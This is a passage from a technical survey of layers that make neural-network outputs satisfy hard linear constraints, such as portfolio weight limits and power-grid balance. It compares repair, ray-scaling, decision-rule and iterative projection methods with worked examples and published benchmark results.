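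xᵢ − η(xᵢ − lᵢ), where η = (Σx − D) / (Σx − Σl).

If the sum is too low, it raises every value by the same fraction of its distance to its maximum:

xᵢ + η(uᵢ − xᵢ), where η = (D − Σx) / (Σu − Σx).

The fraction η lies between 0 and 1 whenever D lies between the sum of the minimums and the sum of the maximums. Each new value is then a weighted average of two values within its bounds, so it is within them too. Substituting η into the sum gives exactly D. If a budget has different lower and upper limits, D is whichever limit the proposal breaks. Chen and colleagues note that the method extends to any single weighted total.

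In the three-asset example, the excess is 0.2 and the weights exceed their minimums by a total of 1.1, so η = 0.182. The table compares the result with those of the other rules.

| Rule | Result for 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 |
|---|---|
| DGAR as printed | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| DGAR with the minimums set aside | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Warin's repair, in the order listed | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Proportional repair | 0.491, 0.409, 0.1 |
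| Nearest feasible point | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |

The last row is the orthogonal projection, which for these limits is also a reallocation. It subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any weight that would fall below its minimum to that minimum. The amount is chosen so that the weights add up to the required total.

On the 30,000-node grid, Chen and colleagues found that the proportional repair took about 6 microseconds and a projection with a commercial solver took 18 milliseconds. A routine written for this particular projection would probably make the difference much smaller.

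E2ELR has a second repair layer for reserve capacity, which moves output between generators without changing the total. Suppose two generators can each produce up to 1 and each can count at most 0.5 of unused capacity as reserve. Demand is 1.1 and the required reserve is 0.8. A proposal of 0.15 and 0.95 balances supply and demand but leaves a reserve of only 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Moving 0.25 from the second generator to the first gives 0.40 and 0.70, with a reserve of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Chen and colleagues prove that the two layers together find a feasible dispatch whenever one exists, though this guarantee does not cover the soft line limits.

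### How a wrong ranking spreads error

Greedy reallocation works well if the network's error is in the lowest-ranked assets. Suppose the maximum total is 1, the solver's weights for three assets are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the network gets the first two right but outputs too much for the third. If it outputs 0.29, the total is 1.09, and DGAR cuts 0.09 from asset 3, which gives the solver's answer. If it outputs 0.31, asset 3 ranks above asset 2, so DGAR takes the whole excess of 0.11 from asset 2, whose weight was correct, and leaves asset 3 at 0.31.

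| Proposal for asset 3 | Sum of absolute errors before | After DGAR | After proportional repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

This mechanism caused the larger errors that Chatigny and colleagues saw after some reallocations, although their DGAR-trained network had the lower average error overall. The proportional repair never restores the exact answer here because it also lowers the two weights that were right, but its result changes smoothly with the proposal.

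The repair can at most double the sum of the absolute errors, as it does in the second row. Clipping never moves a weight further from the solver's, because the solver's weight is within the bounds. Each of these rules then either only lowers weights or only raises them, so the changes add up to exactly the excess or the shortage. That amount cannot be larger than the sum of the absolute errors, because the solver's total respects the budget limit.

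Because DGAR is discontinuous, it can avoid the large errors that continuous corrections must make near a tie. In the fully invested problem with two assets, a network could propose 1 for the asset with the higher expected return and slightly less than 1 for the other, with the two proposals becoming equal at the tie. DGAR would turn these into 1 and 0 on one side of the tie and 0 and 1 on the other, which is the solver's answer.

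Training may not find such proposals. Once DGAR has cut an asset to zero, a small change in its proposed weight usually doesn't change the result, so the training loss can't be used to work out which way to adjust that weight. In the proportional repair, every weight that is not at a bound affects the result.

### Training with the repair attached

In 2023, Chen and colleagues used six grids to compare networks trained with the repair in place and networks that had it added only after training. The table gives the average optimality gaps for networks trained directly on the objective. The gaps include a penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand, which is why they are so large without the repair.

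| Nodes in the grid | Trained with the repair | Repaired afterwards | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.74% | 3.82% | 35.66% |
| 1,354 | 0.63% | 3.24% | 62.07% |
| 6,470 | 1.30% | 11.52% | 40.73% |
| 9,241 | 0.32% | 3.20% | 43.68% |
| 13,659 | 0.21% | 20.59% | 57.58% |
| 30,000 | 0.39% | 7.89% | 108.91% |

Repairing afterwards left gaps 5 to 98 times as large. Projecting the same outputs onto the nearest feasible dispatch gave almost identical gaps (20.59% by either method on the 13,659-node grid), so the crudeness of the proportional rule does not explain the difference. The more likely cause is the plain network, which had to trade cost against a penalty for imbalance. Chen and colleagues say this trade-off makes training very hard to stabilise on large grids. DC3, a third kind of network, reduces its violations during training with a fixed number of correction steps, and its gaps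 after the same repair were only 0.62% to 2.51%.

Guaranteeing feasibility during training is not enough on its own. Chen and colleagues also tested LOOP, which maps the network's output into the feasible set by a different formula. It never broke a hard limit, but its gaps were still between 32% and 53%. They attribute the gaps to the shape of the mapping, which trapped training in a poor local optimum.

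A more recent test found much less to gain from training with the correction. *T-SKM-Net* (2025) uses an iterative correction for linear limits and compares both ways of training on three kinds of problem:

- On a 118-node grid, the average optimality gap was 0.00007 with the correction in training and 0.0001 with the correction added afterwards.
- On quadratic programs with 100 variables, the objective values differed by about 0.01, on values between −10 and −13.
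- On portfolios of S&P 500 shares, the Sharpe ratio (return above a riskless rate, divided by volatility) was 3.02 with the correction in training and 2.93 without.

In these tests the separately trained networks were already good once corrected, so there was little left to improve. The very large factors from 2023 may therefore not be typical. Joint training still seems the safer default when the correction is as quick as a proportional repair, which added less than a millisecond to a batch of 256 problems on the 30,000-node grid. For slower corrections, *T-SKM-Net* offers the compromise of training without the layer at first and switching it on for the last 10% to 20% of training.

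Exact balance also matters when the proxy's output is only used in a simulation. In Van Hentenryck's risk assessment of a simulated day, neither the solver nor E2ELR showed any imbalance between supply and demand. Proxies that don't guarantee balance repeatedly showed imbalances caused by their own errors rather than by the grid.

### Adding class caps

Proportional repair extends to class caps as long as every asset belongs to exactly one class. The method first sets the class totals, then divides each total among the assets in that class.

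For each class, the lowest possible total is the sum of its assets' minimums. The highest possible total is the class cap or the sum of its assets' maximums, whichever is smaller. Given that no minimum exceeds its maximum, a feasible portfolio exists exactly when three conditions hold:

- no class has a lowest total above its cap;
- the lowest totals add up to no more than the upper bound of the budget limit;
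- the highest totals add up to at least the lower bound of the budget limit.

Each condition is plainly necessary. They are also sufficient, because the following procedure then always produces a feasible portfolio:

1. Clip each weight to its bounds.
2. In every class above its cap, lower the weights proportionally towards their minimums until the class total equals the cap.
3. If the portfolio's total is now too high, lower all the weights proportionally towards their minimums. This cannot break a cap.
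4. If the total is too low, work out each class's room, meaning its highest possible total minus its current one. Divide the shortage among the classes in proportion to their room. Within each class, raise the weights proportionally towards their maximums until the class reaches its new total.

The classes together have enough room to cover the shortage because of the third condition, and the assets in each class can absorb that class's share because of how the highest total is defined. Computing time grows linearly with the number of assets, and the method requires no sorting or iteration.

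The proposal that DGAR let through, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, has 0.75 in class A. Step 2 multiplies the first two weights by 0.74/0.75, which gives 0.444, 0.296, 0.20 and 0.05. The total is 0.99, so the procedure stops. If the portfolio had to be fully invested, step 4 would add the missing 0.01. Class A is at its cap, so all of it would go to class B, giving 0.444, 0.296, 0.203 and 0.057. Asset 4 would receive 0.007 of the 0.01 because it is furthest below its maximum, although it has the lowest expected return. Training with the repair attached would let the network learn to avoid such transfers.

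The error bound is slightly weaker than before, as the sum of the absolute errors can at most triple. Lowering a class to its cap can at most double the sum within that class. It also brings the class total closer to the solver's, so the final adjustment of the portfolio's total adds at most the portfolio's original sum.

Checking the three conditions takes only a few additions, so a system can do it before running the network. The conditions do sometimes fail in practice. Chatigny and colleagues drew class caps between 0.2 and 1 and lower bounds on the total between 0.6 and 1. If all the assets belong to two classes with caps of 0.25 each, the total cannot exceed 0.5, which is below even the smallest lower bound.

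A minimum total for a class can be handled the same way, as a cap on the total of the other assets. The portfolio test in *T-SKM-Net*, for example, required full investment, with at least half the money in a chosen set of large technology shares. This is the same as capping the total of all the other shares at 0.5, so the procedure above could have enforced it without iterating.

### Why overlapping groups defeat it

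Many investors limit sectors and regions at the same time, so one share counts towards two caps. Suppose a portfolio can hold an American bank, an American technology company and a European technology company. American shares may make up at most 0.5 of the portfolio, technology shares may make up at most 0.5, and the portfolio must be fully invested. The only portfolio that meets these constraints has 0.5 in the American bank, nothing in the American technology company and 0.5 in the European one.

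Suppose the network proposes 0, 0.5 and 0. Both groups are exactly at their caps and the total is 0.5 short. Every asset belongs to at least one full group, so a rule that only raises weights cannot add anything. Fixing the total requires lowering the American technology company to zero and raising the other two, but this cannot be worked out from the class totals. The problem cannot arise when the classes don't overlap, because raising an asset in one class then never uses up room in another.

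The test for whether a solution exists also fails. Suppose each pair of three assets may hold at most 0.6. The three caps add up to 1.8, but this sum counts every asset twice, so the total can be at most 0.9. Checking each group on its own would not reveal this. With more assets and irregular overlaps, finding the highest attainable total generally requires solving a linear program.

Nested groups, such as technology shares within all shares, are easy to handle because one can start with the smallest groups and treat each as a single asset in the next larger group. Overlapping caps are also easy to enforce if the portfolio has no minimum total and no asset has a positive minimum, because lowering weights to meet one cap never violates another.

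When classes can overlap in any way, the layer has to enforce all the limits together. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) writes a portfolio's sector caps as Sx ≤ s_max, where each row of the matrix S marks the assets in one sector, and projects the network's allocation onto the feasible set. This form allows an asset to appear in two rows, but the layer must solve an optimisation problem for every output.

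## Enforcing any linear limit with a one-pass formula

When groups overlap, adjusting class totals no longer guarantees a feasible portfolio. Several formulas can still enforce arbitrary linear limits with a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a layer does not have to solve an optimisation problem for every output. Most of these formulas restrict either the number of limits or how the limits may change between problems.

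### HardNet's correction

The linear formula in HardNet, which Min and Azizan developed, changes only the quantities that break a limit and holds the others still. Write the limits as g ≤ Ax ≤ b, where each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one limit. Let v list the change that each row needs: the shortfall if Ax̂ is below its lower bound, minus the excess if it is above its upper bound, and zero otherwise. The corrected output is

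x = x̂ + A′(AA′)⁻¹v.

Multiplying both sides by A gives Ax = Ax̂ + v. Every quantity that broke its limit therefore moves exactly to its bound, and every other limited quantity keeps its value. The formula makes the smallest change that does this. The result is not always the nearest feasible point, because the formula never uses the slack in limits that already hold.

The formula solves the overlapping example that reallocation could not solve, in which American shares and technology shares may each make up at most 0.5 of a fully invested portfolio. The proposed weights were 0 for the American bank, 0.5 for the American technology company and 0 for the European technology company. The formula has to raise the total from 0.5 to 1 while leaving both groups at 0.5, and only the feasible weights, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, do so.

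The formula can produce short positions. Given the proposal 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, it leaves each group at 0.4 and raises the total to 1. The result is 0.6, −0.2 and 0.6, with a short position in the American technology company. Ruling out short positions would take three more rows in A, but (AA′)⁻¹ exists only if the rows of A are linearly independent, and a matrix with three columns has at most three independent rows.

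This restriction excludes most portfolio problems, because limits on every asset already use one row per asset and leave none for a budget limit or a class cap.

The formula works well within this restriction. Min and Azizan's benchmark with 100 variables has 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, which makes 100 rows, the most the formula allows. HardNet's outputs satisfied all of these limits, and their average objective value was within 1.3% of the solver's. HardNet took 7 milliseconds for the whole test set, while the solver took 1,182 milliseconds. The formula needs no anchor and uses each problem's own A and b, so it stays valid when the limits change, provided the rows remain independent.

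### CAffNet tries subsets of the limits

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove the restriction by applying the correction to many small groups of limits instead of all of them at once. With every limit written as an upper bound, Ax ≤ b, the layer works as follows:

1. If the raw output is feasible, return it.
2. Otherwise, list every subset of the limits that has no more members than there are weights.
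3. For each subset, move the raw output to the nearest point where all the limits in the subset hold exactly.
4. Discard the points that break any limit, and return the remaining one closest to the raw output.

A second network can add a shift w in step 3 that moves the point along the surface where the subset's limits hold. Training can then lead to a better point than the nearest one.

At least one candidate is always feasible if the problem has a solution. The feasible portfolios form a bounded set with flat sides, so the set has corners. At each corner, the number of independent active limits equals the number of weights, and together they determine the point. The subset made of those limits therefore produces the corner as a candidate, which is feasible.

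Without the shift, CAffNet is orthogonal projection by exhaustive search. The nearest feasible point has some set of active limits, and the search always tries an independent subset of them that defines the same surface. This exhaustive search is also why CAffNet takes so much computation. The four-asset instance has 12 one-sided limits and 793 subsets to try. A problem with twelve assets, a minimum and a maximum for each, two bounds on the total and three class caps has 29 limits and about 123 million subsets.

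Zhao and colleagues tested the layer on 1,000 problems, each with five variables, three equalities and five inequalities, which gives 1,023 subsets per problem. CAffNet broke no limit and took 1.3 seconds, while the solver took 25.7 seconds. HardNet took 0.002 seconds but broke almost every equality, though they had purposely used it outside its assumptions. At CAffNet's speed per subset, the twelve-asset portfolio would take over two and a half minutes, far longer than a solver needs.

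A lighter version tries only single limits and subsets of the largest size. It cut the time in the test by 45% without changing the result, but it would still leave 52 million subsets to try for the twelve-asset portfolio. CAffNet therefore suits problems with few variables, such as controlling a robot with two inputs. The robot got stuck near an obstacle when Zhao and colleagues added the correction to an already trained network, but it arrived close to its goal when the correction was in place during training.

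CAffNet remains valid when the limits change. If the bounds change but the coefficients don't, a developer can compute the matrices for step 3 once and reuse them. The output can jump when two candidates are equally close to the raw output.

### Scaling along a ray to an anchor

Pulling the output towards an anchor works for any number of linear limits, including overlapping ones. Let x₀ be an anchor with some slack in every inequality and let d = x̂ − x₀ be the step from the anchor to the raw output. The largest share of the step that keeps every limit a′x ≤ b is

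α = the smallest of 1 and all the ratios (b − a′x₀) / (a′d) for which a′d is positive.

Each ratio is the slack at the anchor divided by the slack the full step would use. The layer outputs x₀ + αd and needs about one multiplication for each pair of limit and asset. If the portfolio must be fully invested, the layer first subtracts the average of d from each of its entries so the step doesn't change the total.

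Suppose the two caps in the three-asset example are 0.7 instead of 0.5. The problem is then two-dimensional, because two of the weights determine the third. An anchor of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 leaves slack of 0.1 in both caps. For the proposal 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the full step would raise American shares by 0.2 and technology shares by 0.1. The ratios of slack to increase are 0.5 and 1, so the layer takes half the step and returns 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, which puts American shares at their cap of 0.7.

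*RAYEN* (Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues, 2023) made this a standard layer with a slow preparation phase and a fast running phase. The preparation phase solves linear programs to remove redundant limits and find any equalities hidden among the inequalities. It then picks an interior point as the anchor. With caps of 0.5, for example, full investment turns both caps into equalities, so the three-asset problem has no interior. In the running phase, the network outputs a step and the layer shortens it if necessary, so the result is feasible for any input and any network parameters.

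*Learning to Solve Optimization Problems with Hard Linear Constraints* (Li, Kolouri and Mohammadi, 2022) introduced LOOP-LC, which also works along rays but rescales every output. The network outputs a point in a cube, and the layer stretches or shrinks each ray so that the cube's surface lands on the boundary of the feasible set. A point halfway to the cube's surface lands halfway to the boundary. No two points give the same result, but the stretching can be very uneven when the feasible set is long in some directions and narrow in others. This mapping produced the large optimality gaps in the power-grid tests by Chen and colleagues.

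### Why training loses its signal at the boundary

If the proposal in the three-asset example had been 0.2, 0.8 and 0, the step would have been twice as long in the same direction. The layer would have taken a quarter of it and again returned 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. Every raw output further along that ray gives the same portfolio.

This is a problem for training, which adjusts the network according to how small changes in the raw output affect the loss. Changes along the ray don't affect the loss, so training gets no signal about whether the step is too long. While the raw output remains outside the feasible set, training can move the result along the boundary but not into the interior. If the solver's portfolio is in the interior and the loss is squared distance, the result can settle at the boundary point closest to that portfolio, where no small change in the raw output reduces the loss.

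Orthogonal projection has the same weakness, and it is worse at a corner. The corner is the nearest feasible point for a wedge of raw outputs, so small changes in any direction leave the result unchanged. If the corner is the wrong one, that training example provides no signal. Ray scaling sends only one ray to each corner, so changes in other directions still have an effect.

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, found this kind of difference when they trained networks to distribute taxis over 150 zones of New York. Networks with ray-based layers served 84% of demand, compared with 72% for a network with orthogonal projection. They attribute the shortfall to lost training signal. HardNet and DC3 also reached 84%, but both needed a final projection at inference to make their outputs exactly feasible.

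### Soft-Radial Projection

Schneider and Kuhn's own layer keeps the signal by never quite reaching the boundary. It first finds the point q that ordinary ray scaling would return, then goes only part of the way there:

x = x₀ + r × (q − x₀).

The fraction r increases with the distance between the raw output and the anchor, and approaches 1 without reaching it. One choice is

r = ε + (1 − ε) × ‖d‖² / (‖d‖² + λ),

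where ε is a small positive number and λ sets how quickly r grows. The table applies it to the three-asset example with ε = 0.05 and λ = 1.

| Raw output | Ordinary ray scaling | Soft-radial layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.392, 0.225, 0.383 |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.380, 0.259, 0.361 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.396, 0.212, 0.392 |

The three raw outputs lie on one ray and now give three different portfolios. Schneider and Kuhn prove that, in general, the layer matches every possible raw output with exactly one interior point, and that wherever the layer's derivative exists, it is nonzero in every direction. However, the layer's output responds less as the raw output moves away from the anchor. To get 99% of the way to the boundary in this example, the raw output must be 9.7 units from the anchor, although the portfolio weights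 are all below 1. Moving one unit further would then cover only about 0.2% of the distance from the anchor to the boundary.

The layer can also move outputs that are already feasible. In the last row of the table, it moved one most of the way back to the anchor. A developer therefore cannot simply attach the layer to a trained network. In a test on quadratic programs, doing so gave an average optimality gap of 24%, compared with 18% for RAYEN. Further training with the layer attached reduced the gaps to 2.9% and 3.6%, respectively.

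### The value lost by staying off the boundary

Because the solver's portfolio normally has active limits, it lies on the boundary, where the soft-radial layer cannot go. Schneider and Kuhn bound the loss. Suppose the raw output can be at most M away from the anchor, the solver's answer is at distance T from it with T ≤ M, and moving the decision by one unit changes the objective by at most L. Pointing the raw output straight at the solver's answer, at distance M, brings the result to within (1 − r)T of it. The best attainable objective value is therefore worse than the solver's by at most

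L × (1 − r) × T, with r taken at distance M.

In the four-asset instance with full investment, the anchor 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.365 away from the optimum. Moving one unit without changing the total changes the expected return by at most 4.47 percentage points. With the same ε and λ, the bound on the loss is 0.31 percentage points for M = 2 and 0.015 for M = 10. The loss can be very small, but only if the network produces large raw outputs, where the training signal is weak. The bound also assumes that training finds the best reachable raw output.

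Schneider and Kuhn tested this trade-off on 1,024 quadratic programs whose optimum lies on the boundary. This test is more relevant to a proxy that imitates a portfolio solver than tests with interior optima. They measured the remaining loss as a share of the improvement from the anchor to the optimum. With no cap on the raw output, the older RAYEN layer did slightly better, at 5.3% compared with 6.4% for the soft-radial layer.

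Both ray-based layers can also do much worse than projection. On a problem of routing flows through an eight-node network, their relative optimality gaps were about 1.5, while that of orthogonal projection was 0.10. One possible reason is that the feasible set is narrow, so any anchor is close to some limit and small errors lead to large corrections. Projection was slower, however, taking 456 milliseconds compared with about 1 millisecond for the ray-based layers.

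### The test on eleven funds

The strongest result for the soft-radial layer comes from a portfolio test in which the network chooses weights from recent market data rather than imitating a solver. The weights cover eleven exchange-traded funds, with each capped at 0.25, and must sum to 1. Schneider and Kuhn trained the network on data from 2010 to 2018 to maximise the Sharpe ratio after trading costs, and tested it on data from 2021 to 2025. The table gives averages over five training runs with different random seeds, and standard deviations in brackets. Turnover is the share of the portfolio replaced at each step.

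| Layer | Sharpe ratio | Turnover | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-radial | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.04 (0.02) | 0.76 ms |
| RAYEN | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.68 ms |
| HardNet, adapted | 0.46 (0.21) | 0.16 (0.04) | 6.87 ms |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.44 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.02) | 5.81 ms |
| Softmax, without the caps | 0.65 (0.09) | 0.11 (0.02) | 0.34 ms |

The HardNet row is weak evidence of how the original formula performs, because Schneider and Kuhn used a modified version. Eleven asset ranges and a total make twelve constraints on eleven weights, so they replaced the correction with an approximate one and added an exact projection at test time.

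The small standard deviations make the lead over RAYEN look more secure than it is. They measure only the randomness of training, since all five runs use the same five years of market data. A Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a sampling error of roughly 0.45, although much of that error is common to both layers. The two layers' ratios were 0.87 and 0.85 on 50 individual shares, and 0.83 and 0.82 on eleven industry sectors.

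The soft-radial layer's lead may also come from its pull towards even diversification, not only from a better training signal. With equal caps, the anchor is the equally weighted portfolio, and the layer shrinks every output towards it. Because market data are very noisy, this shrinkage could by itself improve results and reduce trading, which fits the low turnover. In a proxy for a solver, the same shrinkage would only add error, because the solver's answer contains no noise.

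### When the limits change, the anchor has to change too

An anchor is guaranteed to satisfy only the limits it was computed for. In the three-asset example, the anchor holds 0.6 in American shares. If the cap on them drops from 0.7 to 0.55, the anchor breaks the cap, and ray scaling no longer guarantees an output within the limits. RAYEN prepares its anchor once for a fixed feasible set, and Min and Azizan point out that changing limits would require a new interior point for every input. LOOP-LC finds new ones by solving an optimisation problem each time, which loses much of the speed.

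Some problems have a formula for the anchor. With a fixed total of 1 and a maximum uᵢ for each asset, Schneider and Kuhn use uᵢ divided by the sum of all the maximums. This is strictly below uᵢ whenever the maximums sum to more than 1, so the formula gives an anchor for any such set of limits with almost no computation. For the taxis, all limits are proportional to fleet size, so the layer scales a single anchor in the same proportion.

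For a small power grid with changing demand, feasible points were computed at four demand levels, and points for the levels in between were found by interpolation. The interpolated points are feasible whenever the coefficients are fixed and the bounds depend linearly on the changing quantity. If x₁ meets the limits at demand s₁ and x₂ meets them at s₂, their average meets the limits at the average demand, because averaging both sides of each inequality preserves it. The same holds for any weighted average. However, the number of points to compute grows exponentially with the number of limits that change independently.

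### A safe point for every input in a range

Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, replace the fixed anchor with a function of the data. A task network proposes a good decision, a second component called the safe network supplies a feasible one, and the layer mixes them:

x = (1 − α) × task output + α × safe point.

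The layer uses the smallest share α that repairs every broken limit. If the task output exceeds a limit by p and the safe point satisfies it with slack s, that limit requires α = p / (p + s), and the layer takes the largest such value. This is ray scaling with the safe point as a moving anchor. Before mixing, a closed-form projection adjusts the task output to meet any equalities, so mixing preserves them.

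Despite its name, the safe network in their tests is a plain linear function of the data, known in robust optimisation as a linear decision rule. A developer computes its coefficients once, before training. In the three-asset example, let the cap c on American shares vary between 0.6 and 0.8 while the cap on technology shares stays at 0.7. One rule is

- American bank: 0.2 + c/3;
- American technology company: c/3 − 0.1;
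- European technology company: 0.9 − 2c/3.

These weights always sum to 1, and American shares hold 0.1 + 2c/3. The slack in their cap is therefore

c − (0.1 + 2c/3) = c/3 − 0.1 = (c − 0.6)/3 + 0.1.

The last form proves that the rule is safe. Since c − 0.6 is never negative in the stated range, the slack is at least 0.1 for every c in that range, including untested values. The other limits have similar proofs.

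The general method automates this step. It describes the range of inputs by linear inequalities and requires the slack in each limit to equal a constant plus non-negative multiples of the slacks in those inequalities. By linear programming duality, if a linear slack is at least t over the whole range, some such combination proves it. This replaces infinitely many conditions, one for each input, with a finite list. A single linear program finds both the rule and the proofs, and makes the smallest slack as large as possible.

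For c = 0.6, the rule gives a safe point of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If the task network outputs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, American shares are 0.2 above their cap, while at the safe point they are 0.1 below it, so α is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds. The result is 0.367, 0.233 and 0.4, which puts American shares exactly at the 0.6 cap.

The guarantee holds only for inputs inside the stated range, which a system can check with a few additions. The range must also contain only problems that have a solution. NeuralEF's training range does not meet this condition, because it includes class caps that make the minimum total unreachable. Even if every problem has a solution, a single linear rule may not work for all of them. When the coefficients change with the data, the slack becomes quadratic, and Constante Flores and colleagues solve a semidefinite program instead. This method's proofs are also valid, but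 it can miss safe rules.

Tests of the method covered a bond portfolio with 16 variables, in which maturities and ratings varied by up to 40%, and power grids with up to 200 nodes. Each test used 100 random inputs.

| Problem | Average gap | Worst gap | Gap of the safe point alone | Time | Solver's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond portfolio | 2.35% | 6.37% | 48.56% | 2.8 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 14-node grid | 0.00% | 0.00% | 31.15% | 2.1 ms | 0.6 ms |
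| 118-node grid | 1.27% | 2.00% | 21.51% | 2.3 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 200-node grid | 0.99% | 1.78% | 11.54% | 2.5 ms | 5.5 ms |

No output broke a limit. On the bond portfolio, however, the solver was 14 times as fast as the proxy and had no gap, so the proxy offered no advantage for single problems of that size. These times are for problems run one at a time. A graphics processor can run many network passes at once, which would favour the proxy in a large simulation.

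Training can also stall near the safe point. On a 30-node grid, a network trained from scratch ended with a gap of 10.6%, close to the safe point's own gap of 10.2%. When Constante Flores and colleagues first trained the task network to copy the safe point and then trained it on the objective, the gap fell to zero.

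## Enforcing limits with an iterative correction

A layer can avoid the restrictions of the one-pass formulas by repeating a small correction many times, so that each step removes part of the remaining violation. However, most of these methods become exactly feasible only after infinitely many steps, so stopping after a finite number can leave some violation.

### Solvers inside the network

The first layers of this kind put a complete solver after the network. OptNet, which Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter published in 2017, solves a quadratic program for every output. In 2019, Akshay Agrawal and colleagues published cvxpylayers, which accepts a much wider range of convex problems. Training also requires the derivative of the solution with respect to the raw output. Both layers compute it from the equations that hold at the solution, without retracing the solver's steps.

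These layers are general but slow. In *FSNet*, Nguyen and Donti (2025) used OptNet's solver to project outputs onto the limits of quadratic programs with 100 variables. The projection took about 3.6 times as long as solving the original problems with an ordinary solver, which defeats the purpose of a proxy. In a test by Grontas and colleagues, 25 passes through the training data took about ten minutes with cvxpylayers and 4 seconds with their own layer, Πnet. Part of the difference comes from hardware, because cvxpylayers cannot use a graphics processor. Without one, Πnet took 28 seconds.

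### DC3 solves the equalities first

DC3, which Priya Donti, David Rolnick and Zico Kolter introduced in 2021, replaces the solver with two simpler operations. If a problem has 100 variables and 50 equalities, the network outputs 50 of the variables and the layer solves the equalities for the other 50. The layer then takes a fixed number of gradient steps that reduce the squared violation of the inequalities, and adjusts the solved variables at each step so that the equalities still hold.

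Suppose a fully invested portfolio has two assets, with asset 1 capped at 0.6. The network outputs a weight of 0.8 for asset 1, which leaves 0.2 for asset 2. The squared violation is (0.8 − 0.6)² and its slope is 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers asset 1 by 0.04 to 0.76 and raises asset 2 to 0.24. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining excess, so asset 1 is at 0.621 after ten steps.

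Larger steps are faster but can overshoot. If asset 1 also has a minimum of 0.59 and the step size is 1.5, the first step takes it from 0.8 to 0.2, the second takes it to 1.37, and the violation keeps growing. The safe step size is hard to guess for a large problem because every broken limit adds its own correction.

### Πnet splits the limits into two easy sets

Πnet computes the orthogonal projection, which never increases the error when the limits are convex. To do this, it splits the limits into two sets that are each easy to project onto. For the four-asset instance, both sets contain lists of seven numbers: the four weights, the portfolio's total and the totals of the two classes. The first set contains every list in which the three totals equal the sums of the corresponding weights. Finding the nearest such list takes one matrix multiplication. The second set contains every list in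 which each number is within its own bounds, and clipping finds the nearest one. A list in both sets describes a feasible portfolio. If the portfolio must be fully invested, the first set also requires the weights to sum to one.

To find the right point in both sets, Πnet uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which keeps a running point s and repeats three operations:

1. Let z be the point of the first set nearest to s.
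2. Compute 2z − s, blend its weights with the raw output x̂ by the formula (2z − s + 2σx̂)/(1 + 2σ), and clip the result to the second set. Call this t.
3. Add ω(t − z) to s.

The settings σ and ω affect the algorithm's speed but not its final answer. The table shows the algorithm applied to the two-asset example with σ = ½ and ω = 1, starting from the raw output. The nearest feasible portfolio is 0.6 and 0.4.

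| Step | Running point s | z | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.6, 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.45, 0.2 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.6, 0.375 |

The weights in z always sum to 1, but asset 1 exceeds its cap by an amount that halves at every step. The weights in t always respect the cap, but their total is too low. Πnet returns z, so whenever the algorithm stops, the equalities hold apart from rounding, while the inequalities hold only approximately. A budget limit with separate lower and upper bounds counts as an inequality, so the portfolio's total can also be slightly outside those bounds.

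Grontas and colleagues call the output "feasible by design", but that phrase applies to the point that the steps approach. They prove that the steps converge for linear limits whenever the problem has a solution. For curved convex limits, they also require a point that satisfies the first set's equations and lies strictly inside the second set.

With linear limits, the error eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step, and that factor depends on the geometry of the limits. A factor of one half, as in the example, cuts the violation a thousandfold in ten steps, whereas a factor of 0.99 would take 687 steps. With general convex limits, the error may shrink only in proportion to 1/k after k steps. To reduce the number of steps, Πnet rescales the equations before it starts and tunes σ automatically. On a problem with 1,000 variables, the tuning procedure set the number of steps to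 350 without the rescaling and 50 with it.

### Training through the final point

A developer could train the network by tracing the effect of a small change through every step, but this means storing all the steps in memory. Πnet avoids it by using the fact that s eventually stops changing. Write one full step as s ← Φ(s, x̂). At the fixed point, s = Φ(s, x̂), so small changes must satisfy

ds = (∂Φ/∂s) ds + (∂Φ/∂x̂) dx̂.

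Differentiating the fixed-point equation gives a linear system for ds. In the two-asset example, the second entry of s follows the rule s₂ ← s₂/2 + x̂₂/2. At the fixed point, ds₂ = ds₂/2 + dx̂₂/2, so ds₂ = dx̂₂ regardless of how many steps the iteration took.

The computed slope is approximate because Πnet uses the last s in place of the true fixed point. It also solves the linear system with a limited number of iterations, partly because the system's matrix may not be invertible.

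### The comparison with DC3 and JAXopt

Grontas and colleagues compared Πnet with DC3 and with a layer built on JAXopt, a library whose general-purpose solver runs on graphics processors. The small problems had 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the large ones had ten times as many of each. Each test set contained 1,024 new problems. An answer counted as correct if it broke no limit by more than 0.001 and its optimality gap was at most 5%.

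Πnet comfortably met both thresholds. At its default settings, DC3 diverged during training on the large problems. It trained after Grontas and colleagues cut its correction step size to 10⁻⁸, but its violations and gaps on the large non-convex problems were still far too big for practical use. More correction steps and a smaller penalty did not solve this. The JAXopt layer did better than DC3 but worse than Πnet, and needed about 14 hours of training on the large problems.

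The table gives median running times on the convex problems, which are the closest to portfolio selection. The solver is OSQP, run in a mode that reuses its setup from one problem to the next.

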